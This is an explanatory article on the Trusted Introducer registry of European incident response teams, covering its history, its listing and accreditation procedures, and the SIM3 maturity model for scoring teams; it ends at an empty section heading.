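# Trusted Introducer accreditation and the SIM3 maturity model for incident response teams

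## Response teams and the European registry founded in 2000

The Trusted Introducer (TI) is a registry of computer security incident response teams, mostly in and around Europe. It holds contact details for about 500 teams and gives each one a status of listed, accredited or certified. It belongs to TF-CSIRT, a community of response teams that grew out of Europe's university networks and now also includes teams from companies and governments.

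A computer security incident response team (CSIRT) deals with attacks on an organisation's computers and networks. According to TF-CSIRT's *Invitation Package for TI “Accredited” Status*, this work covers preventing incidents, helping to detect attacks, supporting recovery, and handling all contact with outside teams during an incident. Many teams still use the older name CERT (computer emergency response team), which means the same.

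Each team serves a constituency, the people or organisations it works for, which may be a whole country or a single employer. The RIPE NCC, for example, hands out internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East and has its own response team. TF-CSIRT's *RIPE NCC CSIRT (NL)*, the team's entry in the TI directory, gives its constituency as one non-profit association, present in the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates, and lists the blocks of addresses the team answers for. The blocks matter because the victim of an attack usually sees only a numerical address in a log and needs to find a person to contact.

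Suppose a hospital in Poland finds patient files being sent to a rented server in the Netherlands, which an intruder controls through a hijacked machine at a Portuguese university. The hospital's team has no authority over either machine. It needs a Dutch team to copy the server's disk before the intruder wipes it, and a Portuguese team to search the university's login records for where the intruder connected from. Neither team can do much without evidence such as addresses, times, log extracts and perhaps a sample of the malware. But anyone who reads that evidence can work out that the hospital is still open to attack, and how. The Polish team has perhaps an hour to act, and it has never met anyone on the other two teams.

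A registry is meant to let this team check what it has no time to research, including whether an address belongs to a real response team, whether anyone still reads the mail there, and whether those people know how to preserve a disk and will keep quiet about the hospital. Kaskina, in *TF-CSIRT*, reduced these questions to whether a contact is trustworthy, and added that no generally applicable scheme existed for finding out.

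Informal vetting had already caused problems on TF-CSIRT's mailing list. Until September 2000, the list owner admitted people who merely claimed a reference from an existing member. According to TF-CSIRT (2000), some people abused this, and the members agreed that in future a current member would have to send in the request.

A team can supply part of the answer itself by publishing a description of how it works. In 1998 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, published RFC 2350, which sets out what outsiders may expect of a response team and includes a template for this description. The template covers how to reach the team, whom it serves and on whose authority, which services it offers, and how it handles what people send it. In *CERT community*, a review of recognition schemes written for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, Dufková (2013)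 found that the template was widely used. The TI requires it of accredited and certified teams. However, each team writes its own description, so an impostor could also fill in the template.

Teams conventionally mark sensitive information using the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels with which a sender limits how far the information may be shared. RED restricts it to the individual recipients. AMBER lets them share it within their organisation and with clients who need to know, GREEN lets them share it with the wider community, and CLEAR (WHITE in older versions) removes the limit. GÉANT's *Description for eduGAIN CSIRT*, the public description of a team that protects shared university logins, contains a typical promise that the team will treat all incoming information as confidential and respect the labels. The labels do not enforce these limits, so the sender needs some reason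 to believe the promise. TF-CSIRT opens talks marked AMBER or RED at its meetings only to accredited and certified teams.

### From a central service to an introducer

The first incident response team, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, was founded in 1988, just after the Morris worm spread across the early internet. FIRST, a worldwide forum of response teams, followed in 1990. In Europe, the teams of the German and Dutch research networks, DFN-CERT and CERT-NL, invited their peers to a first meeting in 1993 (TF-CSIRT, 2024).

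Don Stikvoort of CERT-NL wrote in a December 1994 e-mail, *FIRST Europe ?* (Stikvoort, 1994), that FIRST was a club and took no part in handling live incidents. CERT/CC was in practice the centre of that activity, he wrote, but it could not and would not play that role for Europe indefinitely. The growing number of European teams would therefore either deal with each other through many bilateral relationships or create a European counterpart to CERT/CC. As he understood it, most of his colleagues wanted the counterpart. They disagreed about when to start and who would organise it, pay for it and do the work.

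Those disagreements took years to work through. The RIPE NCC, which was considering its own bid, observed that nobody disputed the need for European coordination, but no initiative had gathered enough momentum to provide it. TERENA, the association of Europe's research and education networks, called for proposals in autumn 1996. DANTE and UKERNA jointly won the contract for the pilot, SIRCE (Security Incident Response Coordination for Europe). According to the announcement, *SIRCE to be awarded to DANTE and UKERNA*, UKERNA, which ran the British academic network, brought an established response team, and DANTE brought experience of managing services across Europe. According to RIPE's *History of EuroCERT*, the pilot started in May 1997 under the name EuroCERT and added incident coordination a year later, with UKERNA alone in charge.

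The EuroCERT pilot closed on 15 September 1999. TF-CSIRT's *Some Milestones*, a timeline written long afterwards, states that EuroCERT failed for many reasons. But according to TF-CSIRT's *Minutes of the Meeting to Discuss Future Collaborative Activities Between CERTs* (1999), the staff had dealt with more than 5,400 incidents in 17 months and closed all but about 100, and the response from users was generally positive. UKERNA had trouble recruiting, though, and a single resignation ended the pilot ahead of schedule. No permanent successor followed, mainly because the networks' needs differed too much for them to agree on what the service should be. They were also unlikely to pay for it in full.

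Nine days after the closure, 27 people from 18 organisations met in Amsterdam to save what they could. They started from a list of 18 possible joint activities and removed the operational ones: coordinating incidents, a round-the-clock contact point, early warning, vulnerability reports and emergency back-up. A forum that handled and coordinated incidents would have needed three to five full-time staff a year, which the participants thought impractical to fund. DANTE offered half a post on a best-efforts basis, but nobody accepted the offer, partly because several delegates doubted DANTE's neutrality.

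Instead, the delegates added a "trust broker" to the list. It would check the credentials of new teams by an approved method and enter those that passed in a database of genuine teams. The delegates also saw a difficulty for any such scheme, which is that if accredited bodies may accredit others, the founding group soon no longer knows how rigorous the checks are. One suggestion was to allow only one accrediting agency per country, which would follow a documented process that might include site visits.

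The networks turned away from a central body largely because of money, but probably not only for that reason. A shared coordination centre would have required them to agree on what a response team should do for its users, and they had just spent two and a half years learning that they disagreed. They could share an introducer if they agreed only on what one team needs to know about another before sending it a log file, and the teams could keep handling the incidents themselves. The result was in effect the web of bilateral relationships that Stikvoort's colleagues had considered second best in 1994, with a vetted directory added.

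### Levels 0, 1 and 2

TERENA wrote up the scheme and published a call for an operator in spring 2000. The only bid came from M&I/Stelvio, a Dutch company. It offered to run the service for a year for EUR 30,000, according to Vietsch (2000) in *Minutes of 3rd meeting to discuss collaborative activities between CSIRTs in Europe*. TERENA could afford the first year because it still held more than EUR 85,000 in unspent contributions to the EuroCERT pilot. After that, the service was to gradually become self-funding. Teams would pay EUR 450 to apply, whether or not they were accepted, and EUR 600 a year once accepted.

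On the bidders' side, Stikvoort was contract manager and Klaus-Peter Kossakowski was to manage the TI. Both had attended the Amsterdam meeting. The five-person committee that reviewed the bid stayed on as the interim board overseeing the contractor until there were enough approved teams to supply their own board.

The pilot opened on 1 September 2000 with 51 teams on its public list. Eleven days later, TERENA formally established TF-CSIRT, the task force that would oversee the pilot. Under Stikvoort's mission statement for the TI, teams were to describe their services against an established baseline. This was meant to make judgements about the teams objective, and he regarded objectivity as a precondition of trust.

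The levels worked as follows, in the account that Wilhelm (2002), in *Minutes of Techsec-WG meeting at RIPE41*, took down when somebody in the audience asked. (RIPE is the forum of European network operators, and RIPE 41 was its meeting of January 2002.)

- A new team filled in a form with its contact details and entered the list at Level 0, as a "known team".
- It could then apply for Level 2. Once the TI approved the application, the team moved to Level 1, as a candidate.
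- For two months TI staff checked and monitored the candidate, and might visit it. If all was well, the team reached Level 2 and joined the "web of trust".

These levels are unrelated to the 0 to 4 scores in SIM3, the maturity model that TF-CSIRT adopted a decade later. A slide from the RIPE 40 meeting in autumn 2001 describes the procedure as similar to certification without being certification, and adds "No central body". One contractor did keep the list, but it had no say in how any team handled an incident.

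The first three teams to reach Level 2, on 1 January 2001, were CERT-NL, GARR-CERT of the Italian research network, and JANET-CERT of the British one. *Minutes of the 2nd TF-CSIRT Meeting* (Dyer, 2001) records that all three praised the contractor at a meeting that month. Kossakowski was present, so their praise is weaker evidence. They also said that having to think through and write down the service they gave their users had helped them internally, which seems more informative. A delegate from British Telecom wondered how the process, used so far by universities, would apply to business.

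RIPE's *Trusted Introducer*, a slide from autumn 2001, lists 12 teams at Level 2, including Siemens, the Swedish operator Telia and two teams from British Telecom. It also lists seven candidates at Level 1. RIPE's equivalent slide from January 2002, also titled *Trusted Introducer*, lists 19 teams at Level 2, including all seven earlier candidates.

The most likely reason every candidate passed is that most were already known, though good preparation or low standards could also explain it. At this stage, the levels mostly formalized trust that already existed. The first three teams to pass had all sent people to Amsterdam in 1999, as had several of the later ones.

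That could not last, because the number of teams kept growing. Kossakowski (2013) wrote that Europe needed a more formal approach in 2000 because it had too many teams and no framework that would scale. UKERNA knew of 36 European teams in 1999, or 630 possible pairs, and a sociable person could keep up with most of the people involved. The 503 teams in the directory at the end of 2023 make about 126,000 pairs. The counts in TF-CSIRT's timeline show that the mix of teams also changed.

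| End of year | Teams in directory | Research networks | Commercial | Government | Accredited | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 105 | 46 | 41 | 18 | 55 | not yet offered |
| 2014 | 207 | 65 | 79 | 63 | 110 | 11 |
| 2017 | 326 | 73 | 177 | 76 | 163 | 22 |
| 2020 | 415 | 78 | 239 | 98 | 224 | 36 |
| 2023 | 503 | 79 | 306 | 118 | 301 | 46 |

The research networks that founded the scheme fell from almost half of the directory to less than a sixth. In September 2000, Kossakowski asked why some teams found the Trusted Introducer more attractive than FIRST. One suggested answer was that FIRST, which had 86 members at the time, had become so large that its members were anonymous.

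### Who runs the service now

TF-CSIRT's *Trusted Introducer* describes the three statuses that have since replaced the numbered levels. A listed team appears in the directory with basic information about itself and has the endorsement of the existing community. An accredited team was listed first and has committed to a defined level of good practice and to the TI's policies. A certified team is an accredited team that has also shown auditors that it meets a required level of maturity under SIM3, which scores how far a team has written down, approved and reviewed the way it works.

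Under the house rules that TF-CSIRT (2023) adopted, the accredited teams elect a steering committee of a chair and six members, who serve three-year terms. The committee sets the requirements for every status and rules on objections and certifications. It can also suspend a team by majority vote, with any members from that team recused. Listed teams may attend the general meetings but cannot vote. A separate team handles the TI's day-to-day work, including guiding applicants and maintaining the registry.

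TERENA originally held the contract for the TI. It later merged with DANTE to form GÉANT, which continued to buy the TI as an outside service. By 2018 GÉANT and the steering committee had agreed that TF-CSIRT should move to another host. The RIPE NCC offered money and organisational help in return for a seat on the supervisory board (Burdiek, 2021). The legal move to the Open CSIRT Foundation (OCF), the Dutch foundation that maintains SIM3, took effect on 12 July 2022, and operations followed in September. The OCF now organises the TI with its own staff, contractors or volunteers from the membership.

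The new foundation's boards included two people whose company had made its bid 22 years earlier. Kossakowski had a seat on the Board of Commissioners, and Stikvoort had one on the Board of Directors (TF-CSIRT, 2022).

The power to suspend teams has been used in a serious case at least once. According to GÉANT, an emergency meeting in March 2022 on support for Ukraine and on issues with Russian and Belarusian teams led to the suspension of the teams from both countries, evidently because of the war. A team could meet every written requirement of its status and still be suspended, because the other members also had to be willing to keep sharing information with it.

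## Listed and accredited teams: endorsement and verified information

When the Polish hospital's team looks up its Dutch and Portuguese counterparts, it needs to know how much it can rely on their directory status. A team becomes listed when existing members vote for it. It becomes accredited after TI staff have checked who supplied its information, and it stays accredited only while it keeps that information current. Neither step tests how well the team handles incidents, which the TI leaves to certification.

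### How a team gets listed

The most detailed account of the listing rules is the *Invitation Package for TI “Listed” Status* (2022), issued by PRESECURE Consulting, the German company that then operated the TI. The rules seem to have changed little since. The application form, TF-CSIRT's *TI Template* (2026), differs from its predecessor only in its web links, and TF-CSIRT's guide for applicants, *TI Listing*, which was online in July 2026, describes the same vote as the 2022 package. The steps for becoming listed are as follows.

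1. The team looks for two sponsors among the accredited or certified teams and e-mails the TI a short form. The form asks for the team's name, host organisation, country and founding date, and for two representatives with their phone numbers and encryption keys.
2. The TI replies with a document containing the basic rules, which the team signs and returns.
3. The team receives a private link to a web form. There it describes whom it serves, which internet addresses it answers for, when it is open, what services it offers and how it protects confidential information.
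4. TI staff review the entries and settle any questions with the team. They then announce the candidate to the members and open the vote.
5. The members have three weeks to support the candidate, object or abstain. The candidate needs at least two votes in support and no objection.

The keys are for PGP, a system for protecting e-mail. Each user has a public key and a secret key. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message that only the secret key can open, or to check that a signature came from the holder of the secret key.

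The process takes four to five weeks if the team already has sponsors. Listing is free because accredited and certified teams fund it through their fees. According to PRESECURE Consulting, they do this because they want an extensive directory of contacts, including teams that would not pay to be in it.

Two supporters is a low bar, since 301 teams were accredited at the end of 2023 and a candidate needed support from fewer than one in a hundred of them. One supporter may be a TI Associate, an individual expert who no longer belongs to an accredited team, although TF-CSIRT's *TI Services Overview* allows only member teams to give support.

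Under the 2022 rules, a single objection was enough to block a candidate. TF-CSIRT still asks for a vote without objections, but the current guide adds that TI staff will discuss any objection with the objector and the candidate. If they cannot settle it, the decision presumably goes to the steering committee, which rules on objections under the TF-CSIRT house rules. Neither the guide nor the house rules list any grounds for objecting.

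A rejected team may reapply immediately. After three rejections in a row, the TI turns down further applications without a vote, unless the team persuades the steering committee that its circumstances have changed. The TI keeps the data of failed candidates so that it can recognise them if they apply again.

Such a vote should work well against a team with a bad reputation, since any member who knows of the problem can raise it. It works less well against an unknown team, which needs only two supporters. Kaskina acknowledged this limit, noting that listing does not document whether a team has established a stable environment.

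### Why listing expires

For years a team could stay listed indefinitely. At the 50th TF-CSIRT meeting, in Valencia, the steering committee asked members to reconsider this. Its questions, which Kaskina published, included whether listing should have a time limit, whether the TI should exclude teams that no longer respond, and what a sponsor's role was. The committee then recommended defining "listed" more clearly and watching for abuse of the status, which suggests that some teams were presenting it as more than it was.

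A listed team that has not become accredited within three years now needs a new vote on the same terms as the first. Before the vote, it must have two representatives with valid keys and have updated or confirmed its entry within the past 12 months. The members agreed to the time limit in September 2017 by 64 votes to none, with three abstentions, according to TF-CSIRT's voting record.

The members also agreed to show each team's sponsors, but only on the restricted website, so the public cannot see who vouched for a team. Sponsors still risk their reputation among their peers.

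Between votes, a listed team must confirm its information at least once a year or lose its status. In practice the TI seems more lenient, and its services overview describes the upkeep of listed entries as best-effort. Of the first 53 entries in TF-CSIRT's *Team Database* on 6 August 2026, 18 belonged to teams that were neither accredited nor certified. Six of those 18 had not been updated for more than a year, including two last updated in May 2024. The other 35 entries all showed an update from 10 March 2026 or later.

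It is unlikely that all 35 full members had something new to report within five months, so the dates probably also record confirmations that nothing has changed. If so, the old dates mean that nobody confirmed those entries. The team of Baffin Bay Networks, a Swedish company, had been waiting for its new vote since September 2025 and was still in the directory almost eleven months later. It is worth checking the date of a listed team's entry before relying on the phone number.

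### How a team gets accredited

Only a listed team can apply for accreditation. TI staff make the decision, and members can object but do not vote. Accredited teams can vouch for a newcomer at the listing stage but cannot pass on their own status, which avoids the problem that worried the Amsterdam delegates in 1999.

After a team applies, TF-CSIRT sends it an invitation, which the team has 28 days to accept in writing. The team then becomes an accreditation candidate, and two members of the TI staff, its primary and secondary introducers, guide it through the rest of the process. The candidate has three months to supply the required information and satisfy the reviewers. The review usually takes one to four weeks, according to TF-CSIRT's *TI Accreditation*, so TF-CSIRT asks candidates to start within the first two months. A candidate that misses the deadline goes back to being listed, and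 the TI will invite a team at most twice in 12 months.

The three-month limit dates back to the original numbered levels and appears in an early Trusted Introducer slide, *TI process (i)*. According to GovCERT XK's *Trusted Introducer Accreditation Status*, Kosovo's government response team was listed on 16 July 2025 and became a candidate on 14 July 2026, so its three months end in mid-October.

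TF-CSIRT charges a one-off fee of EUR 800, which the candidate owes even if it fails. After that, the annual fee is EUR 1,200, double what it was in 2000.

The criteria use the terms MUST and SHOULD, which TF-CSIRT borrows from internet standards. A MUST is an absolute requirement, while a SHOULD is a recommendation that a team may set aside for a good reason after weighing the consequences. The table compares the 2022 criteria for listed teams with the 2025 criteria for accredited ones.

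| Criterion | Listed | Accredited |
|---|---|---|
| Register two representatives | MUST | MUST |
| Publish contact details; open the full entry to members | MUST | MUST |
| Answer the TI's questions; accept a site visit if needed | MUST | MUST |
| Support the Traffic Light Protocol | MUST | MUST |
| Handle sensitive information securely | MUST | MUST, with a more detailed written policy |
| Publish a description following RFC 2350 | SHOULD | MUST |
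| Help TI staff sign the team's keys | no rule | MUST |
| Confirm the entry | every 12 months | every 4 months |
| Attend meetings; follow the code of practice; use SIM3 for self-assessment | SHOULD | SHOULD |
| Respond to reaction tests | SHOULD | SHOULD |

Listed and accredited teams make largely the same promises, but an accredited team has to explain them in more detail, and the TI checks in with it three times as often. For example, its written policy has to cover how the team sorts incoming information, who can see it and when the team passes it on. The policy also has to mention any laws that affect disclosure or weaken the team's encryption, which the Polish team would want to read about before sending evidence abroad.

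A site visit is a last resort, used when questions by e-mail or phone have failed or there is another pressing reason. The team must allow the visit but does not have to pay for it.

The reaction tests are the criterion closest to what the Polish team needs, because they show whether anyone answers at a team's official contact address. The committee asked in Valencia whether they should be mandatory, but the members have kept them as a recommendation. In May 2017, however, the members voted 43 to none, with two abstentions, to keep support for the Traffic Light Protocol as a MUST. They may have treated the two differently because any team can promise to respect the protocol's labels but could visibly fail a reaction test.

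### What accredited teams gain

The main benefit is access to the full directory. The public can see a team's phone number and business hours, but only accredited and certified teams and TI Associates can see how to reach it outside those hours. They can also see its policies and services and, if the team chose to supply them, its staff size and technical expertise. If the Polish team is only listed and calls at night, it may find only a switchboard number.

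Accredited teams can download the other teams' contact data and encryption keys in bulk, so their own software can use them during an incident. They can also vote and join encrypted mailing lists and closed meetings. Eight months after accreditation, they can apply for certification.

The TI will also register a team in the RIPE database, the public record of who holds which internet addresses in the region. The entry links the team's contact details to the address ranges the team is responsible for, and anyone can look it up.

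There are two alert systems for urgent warnings. One is a mailing list that decrypts each message and re-encrypts it for every recipient. The other is for when the internet is down or unreliable. The TI records a voice message and sends it by phone call and text message to numbers the teams have registered in advance. Whoever answers a call has to enter a PIN. Each team also registers the days and hours when it wants to receive alerts, and it gets none at other times.

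The address ranges also help the TI distribute bulk data to the teams. In early 2014 it distributed a list of about 2.3 million addresses of machines that attackers could have used to amplify floods of traffic against victims. TF-CSIRT says the TI can now pass such data to teams within 24 hours on working days. To improve this service, the TI began to require more precise address data from the teams, since such a list is useful only if each team receives the part that concerns its own networks.

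### Keeping, suspending and losing the status

An accredited team must report a change to its contact details, keys or constituency within two weeks, and any other change within four months. If the TI hears nothing for four months, it asks the team to confirm that the entry is still correct and sends up to two more reminders over the next two months. It then gives formal notice, by signed e-mail and letter, that it will suspend the team within two months.

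A team that stops answering can therefore keep its accreditation for about eight months after its last update. For a listed team, the same sequence starts after a year and ends about 16 months after the last update. The TI may notice a problem sooner, because it also follows up on expired keys and bounced e-mails.

A team's entry must include an encryption key for its e-mail address, but the August 2026 directory shows no encrypted mail for the team at Curaçao's telecommunications regulator, even though the team has been accredited since 2014. Its key may have expired, or the steering committee may have granted an exemption.

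When the TI suspends a team, it tells all other teams and marks the team's entry in the directory. The steering committee then decides whether to lift the suspension or revoke the accreditation. A team that loses its accreditation either returns to listed status or leaves the directory. Unpaid fees can lead directly to revocation.

The committee can also act in urgent situations that the rules do not cover. The suspension of the Russian and Belarusian teams, RU-CERT and CERT.BY, seems to have been such a case. TF-CSIRT's voting record dates it to 28 February 2022, but GÉANT attributed the decision to the March meeting. Fifteen community members had proposed and seconded the motion. Six committee members voted in favour, and two could not attend.

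RU-CERT had been accredited since July 2005, and TF-CSIRT still showed it as suspended in August 2026. Under the house rules, the committee votes on reinstatement once the team has fully remedied the cause of its suspension, which RU-CERT cannot do if the cause was the war.

Members with a complaint about another team are supposed to talk to that team first. If that fails, TF-CSIRT's *Dispute Resolution Procedure* lets them send the details to the steering committee in a signed e-mail labelled RED. If the committee finds significant grounds, it asks the other side to respond and proposes a resolution. Its decision is final.

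### Authentic, current and correct

TF-CSIRT distinguishes three properties of anything a team states about itself.

- **Authenticity** means that the TI can be sure the statement came from the team or its parent organisation, and that nobody altered it on the way.
- **Actuality** means that the statement describes the present state of affairs and not an earlier one. (The word is unusual in English, where most people would say "currency" or "being up to date".)
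- **Correctness** means that reality matches the statement. TF-CSIRT says that checking this essentially requires measuring the team's ability and performance.

Suppose a team states that someone answers its emergency phone all night. The statement is authentic if the team's representative signed it, and it has actuality if it describes the current arrangement. But it is not correct if the person on duty doesn't answer the calls.

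TF-CSIRT states explicitly that accreditation covers only authenticity and actuality, and leaves correctness to certification. A shorter passage in the same package describes accreditation as ensuring "authenticity and correctness", but that looks like a mistake, since nothing in the accreditation procedure measures performance. The rules require a team to make sure its description matches reality, so a false statement would be a breach, but the TI would probably find out only through a complaint, a reaction test or a rare site visit.

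To establish authenticity, the TI has to know that its contact is allowed to speak for the team. It accepts two kinds of proof.

The first is an in-person meeting where a representative shows identification and proves they have the right to represent the team or its parent organisation.

The second method works at a distance and relies on encryption keys. The representative uses a key that another person has certified after checking the representative's identity document. In PGP, the certifier signs the representative's key with their own key, which gives anyone who trusts the certifier a reason to trust the representative's key. The representative still has to prove their right to speak for the team. Accredited teams have to help TI staff sign their keys at meetings because each signature makes later messages easier to verify.

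An impostor who filled in the RFC 2350 template would fail these checks without a convincing identity and a mandate from a real organisation. A real company with an incompetent team could still pass. TF-CSIRT uses "ensure" to mean a high probability, since it regards absolute certainty as impossible in security.

### A truthful but slow team

Suppose the Portuguese university's team states in its public description that it reads e-mail on weekdays and replies within three working days. The statement is authentic, up to date and true, but the reply could come too late for the Polish hospital, which has only an hour.

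The team can still be accredited, because the rules require it to publish its service levels but set no minimum. Kossakowski said in 2013 that one of the TI's principles was to set realistic expectations: "Don't promise something you cannot do". Business hours vary widely among accredited teams. The chemical company BASF lists its team's hours as 24/7, while the team of Bavaria's state office for information security lists a 15:00 closing time on Fridays.

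Suppose a second team also takes three days to reply but promises a reply within two hours. This breaks the rules, but the team can become accredited too, because nobody checks whether the promise is true. The Polish team is better off with the first team, because it can read the description and immediately look for someone faster, perhaps the Portuguese national team. With the second team, it would lose two hours before suspecting anything.

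It seems sensible to have no minimum response time at this stage. TF-CSIRT could require a reply within, say, four hours, but unless it also measured response times, slow teams would have an incentive to claim four hours, and their descriptions would become less reliable. The drawback is that a status which admits such slow teams is arguably not much use in an emergency, and users have to read a team's entry to learn how fast it replies.

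### Accreditation in the ISO sense

Trusted Introducer accreditation differs from accreditation under the standards of ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. Under those standards, a company that wants to show that it manages information security properly hires a certification body, which audits it and issues a certificate. An authority, usually a national one, accredits the certification body by attesting that it is competent and impartial. Testing laboratories can be accredited in the same way, but an incident response team normally has no reason to be.

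The TI reverses this order. Accreditation comes first and involves less scrutiny, and certification builds on it. An accredited team has no authority to certify anyone. TI accreditation is closer to that of a diplomat, where the host country checks that an ambassador represents the state that sent them but does not examine their negotiating skill. A team can choose to include ISO certificates, its own or its host organisation's, in its TI entry.

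The difference matters when teams advertise their status. *The National CIRT has received accreditation within the prestigious European TF-CSIRT*, from the Cyber Security Agency of Montenegro, presents accreditation as confirming the country's institutional maturity, expertise and credibility. The Trusted Introducer (TI) is partly to blame for such claims, since its website says that accredited status "ensures a defined level of best practices". Montenegro's team may well be mature, but it would need certification to show that through the TI.

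## The SIM3 model: what it means by maturity and how it scores it

SIM3, the Security Incident Management Maturity Model, scores a team from 0 to 4 on each of 44 parameters, such as its mandate and how others can reach it in an emergency.

TF-CSIRT relies on SIM3 certification to check that a team's statements are correct, but the model allows only a partial check. An auditor who has read a team's approved procedure for copying a server's disk knows more than someone who has read only the team's directory entry, but hasn't seen the team follow the procedure.

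### Parameters and levels

The parameters fall into four groups, or quadrants. Stikvoort (2015) writes in *SIM3*, the text of version 1, that this division was meant to keep the parameters as independent of one another as possible. The table uses the names from the 2023 text, which renamed several of them.

| Quadrant | Parameters in version 1 | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation (O) | 10 | Mandate, constituency, authority, responsibility, service description, service levels, incident classification, participation in CSIRT systems, organisational framework, security policy |
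| Human (H) | 7 | Code of conduct, staff resilience, skillset description, staff development, technical training, soft skills training, external networking |
| Tools (T) | 10 | IT assets, information sources, shared messaging, incident tracking, resilient voice calls, resilient messaging, resilient internet access, and toolsets for prevention, detection and resolution |
| Processes (P) | 17 | Escalation to management, press office and lawyers; prevention, detection and resolution; specific incident types; audit and feedback; emergency reachability; internet presence; secure information handling; information sources; outreach; reporting to management and to the constituency; meetings; work with peers |

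Each parameter has a letter and a number, such as O-3 for authority. Version 1 left O-6 blank, which is why its ten organisation parameters run up to O-11. A few parameters do not apply to every team. For example, a team that only coordinates the work of others may have no prevention tools of its own, in which case the assessor leaves that parameter out of the score.

The same five levels apply to all parameters. The last column of the next table follows *SIM3 Training* (Caleff, 2019), a set of slides for the Open CSIRT Foundation.

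| Level | State of the parameter | What this level adds | What an auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The team has not thought about it | – | – |
| 1 | Team members know it but have not written it down | Awareness | Staff who can talk about it and make sense |
| 2 | The team has written it down without formal approval | A written description | Sight of the wiki page or informal document |
| 3 | The head of the team, or someone higher, has approved it | Accountability | Sight of the approved document |
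| 4 | Someone above the head of the team regularly checks it | Control | Sight of proof that the checks happen, possibly audit reports |

Level 1 covers both beginners and experienced teams in which a few experts know how to do something but never wrote it down. For the experienced teams, *SIM3 v2 interim* (Stikvoort, Kossakowski and Maj, 2023) advises the assessor to ask several members to explain the same parameter. Their explanations will often differ enough to convince the head of the team that a written version would be useful.

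A document can move from level 2 to level 3 without any change to its text. Team members can edit a wiki page for years until they all agree with it, but it stays at level 2 until the head of the team visibly approves it. Stikvoort's word for this approval is "rubberstamped", but it changes who is answerable. If the Dutch team's confidentiality rules are at level 2, they could be one analyst's notes, which a colleague is free to ignore. At level 3, the head has committed everyone to the rules, so the Polish hospital would at least have someone to complain to.

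### Incident classification from 0 to 4

Incident classification (O-8) is a scheme for sorting incidents by type and preferably also by severity. It helps a team decide what to deal with first when several reports arrive at once. The Portuguese university's team could be at any of the five levels:

- At level 0, nobody on the team has thought about sorting incidents, and the auditor's question gets blank looks.
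- At level 1, the analysts talk about "phishing" and "break-ins" and roughly agree on what they mean. There is no list, though, and two of them might put the hijacked machine in different categories.
- At level 2, the ticket system makes them choose a type from a drop-down list, which the head of the team has never formally approved.
- At level 3, the head has approved the list in writing.
- At level 4, the university's management also has someone check the scheme regularly and tell the team what they found.

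Stikvoort and colleagues give the unapproved drop-down list as an example and expect most ticket systems to contain one. If they are right, a team could probably get from level 0 to level 2 by installing and using a ticket system.

None of these steps requires the list to be good. The 2023 text recommends, but does not require, that teams add severity and priority, and that they keep the scheme simple because every extra category may need its own response time and procedure. A team can therefore score 3 with a list that fits its incidents badly, which is higher than the 2 given to a team with an excellent list that its head has not approved. This may be why the certification profile that the Trusted Introducer (2010) published requires only level 1 here.

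### What level 4 requires

The organisation's own security chief or audit department can carry out the checks required for level 4, as long as someone senior to the head of the team backs them. Management can also hire a contractor or use an audit scheme within a community of response teams. The SIM3 auditor then establishes that these checks take place.

1. There is a process for checking the parameter, on the authority of a level of management above the head of the team.
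2. The process runs regularly. SIM3 has no fixed interval, but good practice is at least once every two years, and most organisations that do this do it annually.
3. The results go back to the team and its head, so that the two sides discuss them.

One purpose is to inform senior managers, who can give their response team clearer policies, better tools or more staff if they know how it really works.

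The clearest evidence is a paragraph in the team's charter that describes the audits and names the parameters they should cover. Often there is no such paragraph, and an audit department may examine the team thoroughly every year without a written scope. In that case, the SIM3 auditor reads a few past audit reports and judges which parameters they covered. Two auditors could reasonably disagree about this, so a 4 is probably less consistent from team to team than a 2 or a 3.

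For national teams and others whose work is set out in law, a parameter automatically scores 4 if the country's cybersecurity legislation covers its subject formally and unambiguously. Stikvoort and colleagues assume that the checks and balances around legislation are more than enough to justify this, but say that the team must still put the law into practice with its own documents and training.

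This assumption seems generous. A statute can define a team's mandate for ten years without anyone checking whether the team keeps to it, and level 4 normally requires such checks. The rule also favors national teams over teams like a chemical company's, whose mandate is unlikely to be in any law. This leniency matters less for outsiders who want to know whether a team has the powers it claims, since a statute is good evidence of that.

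### What the parameters cover

Authority (O-3) is what a team is allowed to do towards its constituency, and responsibility (O-4) is what others expect it to do. Almost every team has more responsibility than authority. For example, a team may be responsible for finding out whether a new threat could hurt its constituency. It may scan the constituents' networks if this disrupts nothing, but if it finds a weakness, it can often only advise the constituents to fix it.

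Some gap of this kind is normal, but Stikvoort and colleagues call a very large one "a recipe for malfunctioning", because the team has to do many things without the power to make them work. Suppose the Portuguese university expects its team to stop intrusions but does not let it demand login records from the computing department. The Polish team would then have found the right people, who still could not help within the hour. SIM3 scores the two parameters separately, so a team can get a 3 for both despite a huge gap between them, and a reader has to compare the two documents to notice it.

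The service level description (O-7) covers how fast a team reacts. At a minimum, SIM3 requires a person to respond to a peer team within two working days. Peers are teams with which the team has a defined relationship, such as membership of the same community. A team that truthfully promises a reply within three working days would still miss this minimum.

Staff resilience (H-2) covers whether the team can carry on when people are ill, on holiday or leaving. It requires at least three members, who may all be part-time. Caleff's reason is that somebody should be able to pick up the phone or read the e-mail, and act on it, at any time. A team that promises round-the-clock staffing needs more than three people.

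The code of conduct (H-1) has to be specific to incident response. An employer's general ethics code does not count, because it was not written for people who handle strangers' confidential data. External networking (H-7) covers whether the team sends its members to meet other teams. The model includes it because Stikvoort and colleagues regard meeting in person as the foundation of trust between teams.

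Shared messaging (T-3) means all team members can read the team's mail and other messages. Without it, the hospital's evidence could sit in the inbox of an analyst who is on leave. An incident tracking system (T-4) records each case and who is doing what about it. A very small team can manage with a shared spreadsheet.

The parameters for resilient phones, messaging and internet access (T-5 to T-7) measure each system against the team's own service levels. A phone system, for example, is resilient enough if the team can still meet those levels when something breaks. This makes sense, since a team that works office hours does not need the equipment of a national emergency centre. But it also means a team can meet the definition more easily by setting lower service levels. Only the phone parameter has a fixed minimum, which is some fallback for an outage, usually mobile phones.

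Emergency reachability (P-9) is probably the parameter that matters most to the Polish team. The process should list the numbers and addresses to use outside normal hours, and perhaps a keyword reserved for true emergencies. It should also discourage misuse, because calling people out at night is expensive. The team has to practise the process from time to time.

Two other processes could help with the rented server and the login records. Escalation to management (P-1) lets a team reach someone more senior than its usual contact, for example when a hosting company's support desk does not answer. Escalation to lawyers (P-3) must also work outside business hours, because a routine deletion job may destroy evidence while the team waits for legal advice.

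### Minimum content

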